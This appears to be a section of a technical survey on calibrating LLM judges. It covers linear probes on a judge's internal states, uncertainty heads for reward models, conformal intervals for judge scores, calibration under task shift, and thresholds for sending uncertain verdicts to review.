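The most extensive comparison for reasoning judges is *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, December 2025). The researchers let a judge write its reasoning and verdict, then trained a linear probe on its internal state at the last token, taken from a middle layer. The probe is a regression head, but it predicts whether the judge's verdict is right instead of how good a text is.

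The researchers trained the probe with the Brier score as the loss, limited its output to between 0 and 1, and kept the judge frozen. The training set had 4,000 pairs of answers with known correct verdicts, half from each part of the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) dataset. One part contains people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the other contains right and wrong answers to questions on math, science, general knowledge, coding and following instructions. The remaining PPE pairs served as a test on familiar material, and JudgeBench and RewardBench served as tests on unfamiliar material.

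The eight judges had 8 to 109 billion parameters. They included prompted Llama and Qwen models, versions of these further trained as judges, and two mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The prompts told every judge to mention any doubts in its reasoning. For comparison, the judges also stated a confidence from 0 to 100 or evaluated each pair ten times. The table gives the ECE for two of the prompted judges. "Agreement" is the share of the ten runs that gave the majority verdict.

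| Test set | Llama 70B: stated | Agreement | Probe | Qwen 32B: stated | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE, correctness | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.025 | 0.108 | 0.137 | 0.028 |
| PPE, preference | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

On correctness, the probe had the lowest error for all six judges that were not mixture-of-experts models. Confidence based on agreement between runs was too high for the Llama judges and too low for the Qwen judges, and using more than ten runs didn't help. Stated confidence was usually second best.

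The order reverses on RewardBench. Radharapu and colleagues explain that the pairs there are easier, so a judge that always sounds confident looks well calibrated. Their specially trained Llama 8B judge was right on 54.9% of JudgeBench pairs, with an ECE of 0.263, and on 84.4% of RewardBench pairs, with an ECE of 0.007. If its calibration errors on JudgeBench were all overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 0.81 there and about 0.84 on RewardBench, so it barely changed while accuracy rose by almost 30 percentage points.

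The probe's poor result has a similar explanation. Radharapu and colleagues describe it as conservative, which they consider an advantage where mistakes have serious consequences. But the judges were right on roughly 55–80% of the probe's training pairs and on up to 94% of the pairs in RewardBench. A probe whose confidence reflects the judges' average accuracy on its training data will be too cautious on easier questions and could be too confident on harder ones.

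The study also calculates AUROC on JudgeBench, where the probe improves little on stated confidence. For Llama 70B, AUROC was 0.581 with the probe and 0.580 with stated confidence, and for Qwen 32B it was 0.712 and 0.692. The probe therefore mostly corrects the level of confidence and does little to improve how confidence ranks judgments. It learned the right level from 4,000 labeled pairs, whereas the calibration tables use the stated confidences unadjusted. Fitting a simple correction to the stated confidences on the same labels would have made the comparison fairer and might have closed much of the calibration gap.

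The choice of loss affected calibration more than theory predicts. In a separate test with Llama 70B on correctness, training with the Brier score gave an ECE of 0.037, while cross-entropy gave 0.150. Both losses have the same ideal minimum, so the difference must come from the training or from how the program converted outputs into probabilities.

The savings of about tenfold claimed in the abstract are relative to running the judge ten times. The judge still has to write its reasoning once, and the probe then adds only a multiplication by one vector. The probe saves almost nothing compared with stated confidence, which takes a few more tokens. It also needs access to the judge's internal states, so it doesn't work with most commercial models, and a developer who retrains the judge may have to retrain the probe.

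### Uncertainty for a regression head

Developers have three main ways to add a measure of likely error to a regression head's score.

The simplest is a second output for the standard deviation. The loss is the negative log probability of the true score $y$ under a normal distribution with the predicted mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\ell = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log \sigma + \text{constant}$$

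Errors add more to the loss when the spread $\sigma$ is small, but a large $\sigma$ is itself penalized, so the best $\sigma$ matches the typical error. Plain squared error does not determine $\sigma$.

A quantile head predicts several percentiles of the score. For the quantile $\tau$, the loss is

$$\ell_\tau = \max\big(\tau\,(y-q),\; (\tau-1)(y-q)\big)$$

For the 90th percentile ($\tau = 0.9$), a prediction one point too low has a loss of 0.9, and a prediction one point too high has a loss of 0.1. The expected loss is therefore lowest when 90% of the true scores fall below the prediction $q$. The 5th and 95th percentiles together give an interval that should contain 90% of scores, and it need not be symmetric.

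Wang and colleagues list the drawbacks of normal distributions and quantile heads in their paper on diffusion reward models. A normal distribution can't represent split opinions. Quantile heads can produce percentiles in the wrong order, such as a 60th percentile below the 50th, and their extreme percentiles are unstable.

Such splits are common. In a dataset with several ratings of each chatbot answer on a scale from 0 to 4, 43% of the answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart. The diffusion model gave distributions with separate peaks for 55.5% of those answers, but also for 37.6% of the answers on which raters nearly agreed, so a second peak is only weak evidence that raters disagree.

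Variance and quantile heads learn how much labels vary among similar texts. An ensemble instead measures the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. The developer trains several heads from different random starting points, then uses their average as the score and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. For example, two answers might have average rewards of 2.0 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 0.4. If each reward can shift by one standard deviation in either direction, the difference lies between 0.7 and 2.3, and the Bradley-Terry probability that the first answer is better lies between 0.67 and 0.91.

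Small heads on a shared backbone make an ensemble nearly as fast as a single judge. However, adding a constant to all of a head's rewards doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so heads can end up with different constants, which would look like disagreement on every response. *RewardUQ* prevents this with a penalty that keeps rewards centered on zero. The paper compares such ensembles with three other methods, including a Bayesian linear head that calculates its uncertainty from the training data in one step. No method was consistently best. Starting from a backbone already trained as a reward model made more difference to the methods that keep the backbone frozen than to the others.

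### Intervals for scores

Conformal prediction can add an error interval to any judge that outputs a number, without retraining it. It needs $n$ texts with human scores, the calibration set. A program calculates the absolute error of the judge's score on each text and finds the error $q$ that ranks

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

from the smallest, where $\alpha$ is the acceptable share of misses. The interval for a new text is its score plus or minus $q$.

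With 99 calibration texts and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest error. If that is 0.8, a score of 3.65 gets an interval from 2.85 to 4.45. The new text's error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 errors, so the chance that it is no larger than $q$ is at least 90%. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that swapping the new text with any calibration text wouldn't change the probabilities. The 90% is also an average over texts, so coverage can be lower for some kinds of text.

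This basic version gives every text's interval the same width. More elaborate versions learn from the five score-token probabilities how wide each interval should be. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine versions on summaries and written reasoning. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* uses several of the same versions on answers about images. The table gives results for R2CCP, the version both papers recommend, with a target of 90%. All the scales run from 1 to 5, so an interval can be at most 4 points wide.

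| Judge and task | Average width | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, consistency of summaries | 0.69 | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o mini, relevance of summaries | 1.97 | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, coherence of summaries | 2.62 | 89.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, math reasoning | 2.15 | 85.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, commonsense reasoning | 2.96 | 85.9% |
| LLaVA-Critic 7B, answers about images | 3.05 | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers about images | 2.85 | 89.8% |

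An interval of 3.05 points on this scale rules out very few scores. The width is only partly due to the judges, because an interval for a human rating must also cover the rater's inconsistency, and only one person had rated each answer about an image. On a set of image captions with several raters, the same judge and method gave intervals 4.5 times narrower. Widths also varied by type of task, from 2.08 for questions of aesthetics to 3.50 for infographics.

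Coverage fell short on the reasoning tasks, and with some other versions it dropped to around 70%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the datasets, with about 200 texts each, were too small. But the guarantee holds for calibration sets of any size, and a small one should widen the intervals without lowering their coverage. Some step in the more elaborate versions probably breaks the theorem's conditions, for instance by using the same texts to fit the model and to measure its errors. Rounding the ends of the intervals to valid ratings raised the coverage, but only to 86.9% on math reasoning.

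Sheng and colleagues also used each interval's midpoint as a new score. For the fluency of summaries, GPT-4o mini's squared error was 3.41 with the expected score and 0.44 with the midpoint, while the rank correlation with human ratings rose only from 0.319 to 0.330. Most of the benefit comes from moving scores to the correct part of the scale, as with other corrections fitted after the fact.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) combines the intervals of three judges by averaging their endpoints, with more weight for judges that have been reliable. The averaged interval has no coverage guarantee, so the method then widens it using another set of human-scored texts. There is still a trade-off between width and coverage, since the versions that consistently reached 90% coverage also had the widest intervals.

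### Unfamiliar inputs

All these methods learn from a set of texts how a judge's signals relate to its errors, and that relation can change when the texts change. Afrin and Shihab studied this for stated confidence on eight tasks, including math, summarization and coding. They corrected each judge's confidence on one task and applied the correction to another.

Their best simple correction, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds of the confidence by a fitted number $T$:

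$$g(s) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

With $T=2$, the confidences of 0.95 and 0.65 in the first example become 0.81 and 0.58, close to the true rates of 0.80 and 0.60. Platt scaling also adds a fitted constant, which can shift all confidences up or down.

For the eight smaller judges, a temperature fitted on another task made the Brier score worse in 13% of cases, and Platt scaling fitted on another task did so in 34%. The difference is probably due to the constant that Platt scaling adds, which encodes how often the judge was right on the old task. For the judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose confidence was already better, Platt scaling from another task made the score worse in 55% of cases. The best method for the smaller judges was to fit a temperature on 16 labeled examples from the new task, which made the score worse in only 9% of cases. Their average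 Brier score was still about 0.24, hardly better than always replying "0.5". Individual results are noisy because each task had only 40 examples.

Afrin and Shihab prove that calibrating a judge's confidence on a new task requires some labels from that task, unless one makes assumptions about it. Suppose all the new texts look alike to the judge, and it could be right on either a quarter or three-quarters of them. The unlabeled data are the same in both cases, so any method without labels must report the same confidence. That confidence is off by at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

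The other methods have the same weakness in different forms:

- Agreement among samples can stay high while accuracy falls. In the question-answering tests of *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, a version that averages the stated confidence of the runs behind the majority answer had an ECE of 17.6% on familiar material and 30.5% on unfamiliar material. Calibration training reduced these to 9.7% and 18.2%.
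- Class probabilities, predicted variances and quantiles all come from functions fitted to the training texts, and nothing in their losses makes them widen on a new kind of text.
- The heads of an ensemble may disagree more on unfamiliar texts, which would be a useful warning. But if they share a backbone and training data, they can also share a mistake.
- Conformal intervals lose their guarantee, because the new texts are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

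### Passing on hard cases

The main practical use of confidence is to decide which verdicts to accept and which to send to a stronger judge or a person. If a review costs $c$, always finds the right verdict, and prevents an error that would cost $L$, it is worthwhile when the judge's probability $p$ of being right satisfies

$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

If a review costs \$1 and an error costs \$10, a judge should send every verdict with a confidence below 0.9 for review. The judge in the first example would accept its verdicts with a confidence of 0.95. Because only 80% of those are right, each one costs an average of \$2 in errors, twice the price of a review.

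A developer with a fixed budget can instead pass on the least certain 30% of pairs, which requires confidence scores that rank the pairs well but not calibrated ones. Wang and colleagues tested this with their diffusion model, measuring certainty by how much the reward samples for two answers overlapped. On pairs that test helpfulness, accuracy rose from 80.8% on all pairs to 88.1% on the 70% the model kept, which implies only about 64% accuracy on the rejected pairs. When the task was to pick the best of several answers to math, science, coding and similar questions, the average gain was only 2.8 points. The main results don't include a scalar model that rejects pairs with similar rewards. Such a model would take less computation and might do nearly as well.

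The two-speed model of Wu and colleagues passes hard cases to its own slow mode, with thresholds set from training pairs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human-labeled examples to find a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. For a threshold fixed in advance, a developer needs at least 59 accepted, human-labeled verdicts without a single error to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 5%. The guarantee assumes that future cases resemble the labeled ones.

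A confidence threshold and a calibration correction have to be chosen together. Afrin and Shihab accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.5, then applied Platt scaling fitted on the other tasks. The correction pushed many confidences below the threshold, so the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37%. The expected cost of the decisions rose, even though the same kind of correction had improved the average Brier score.
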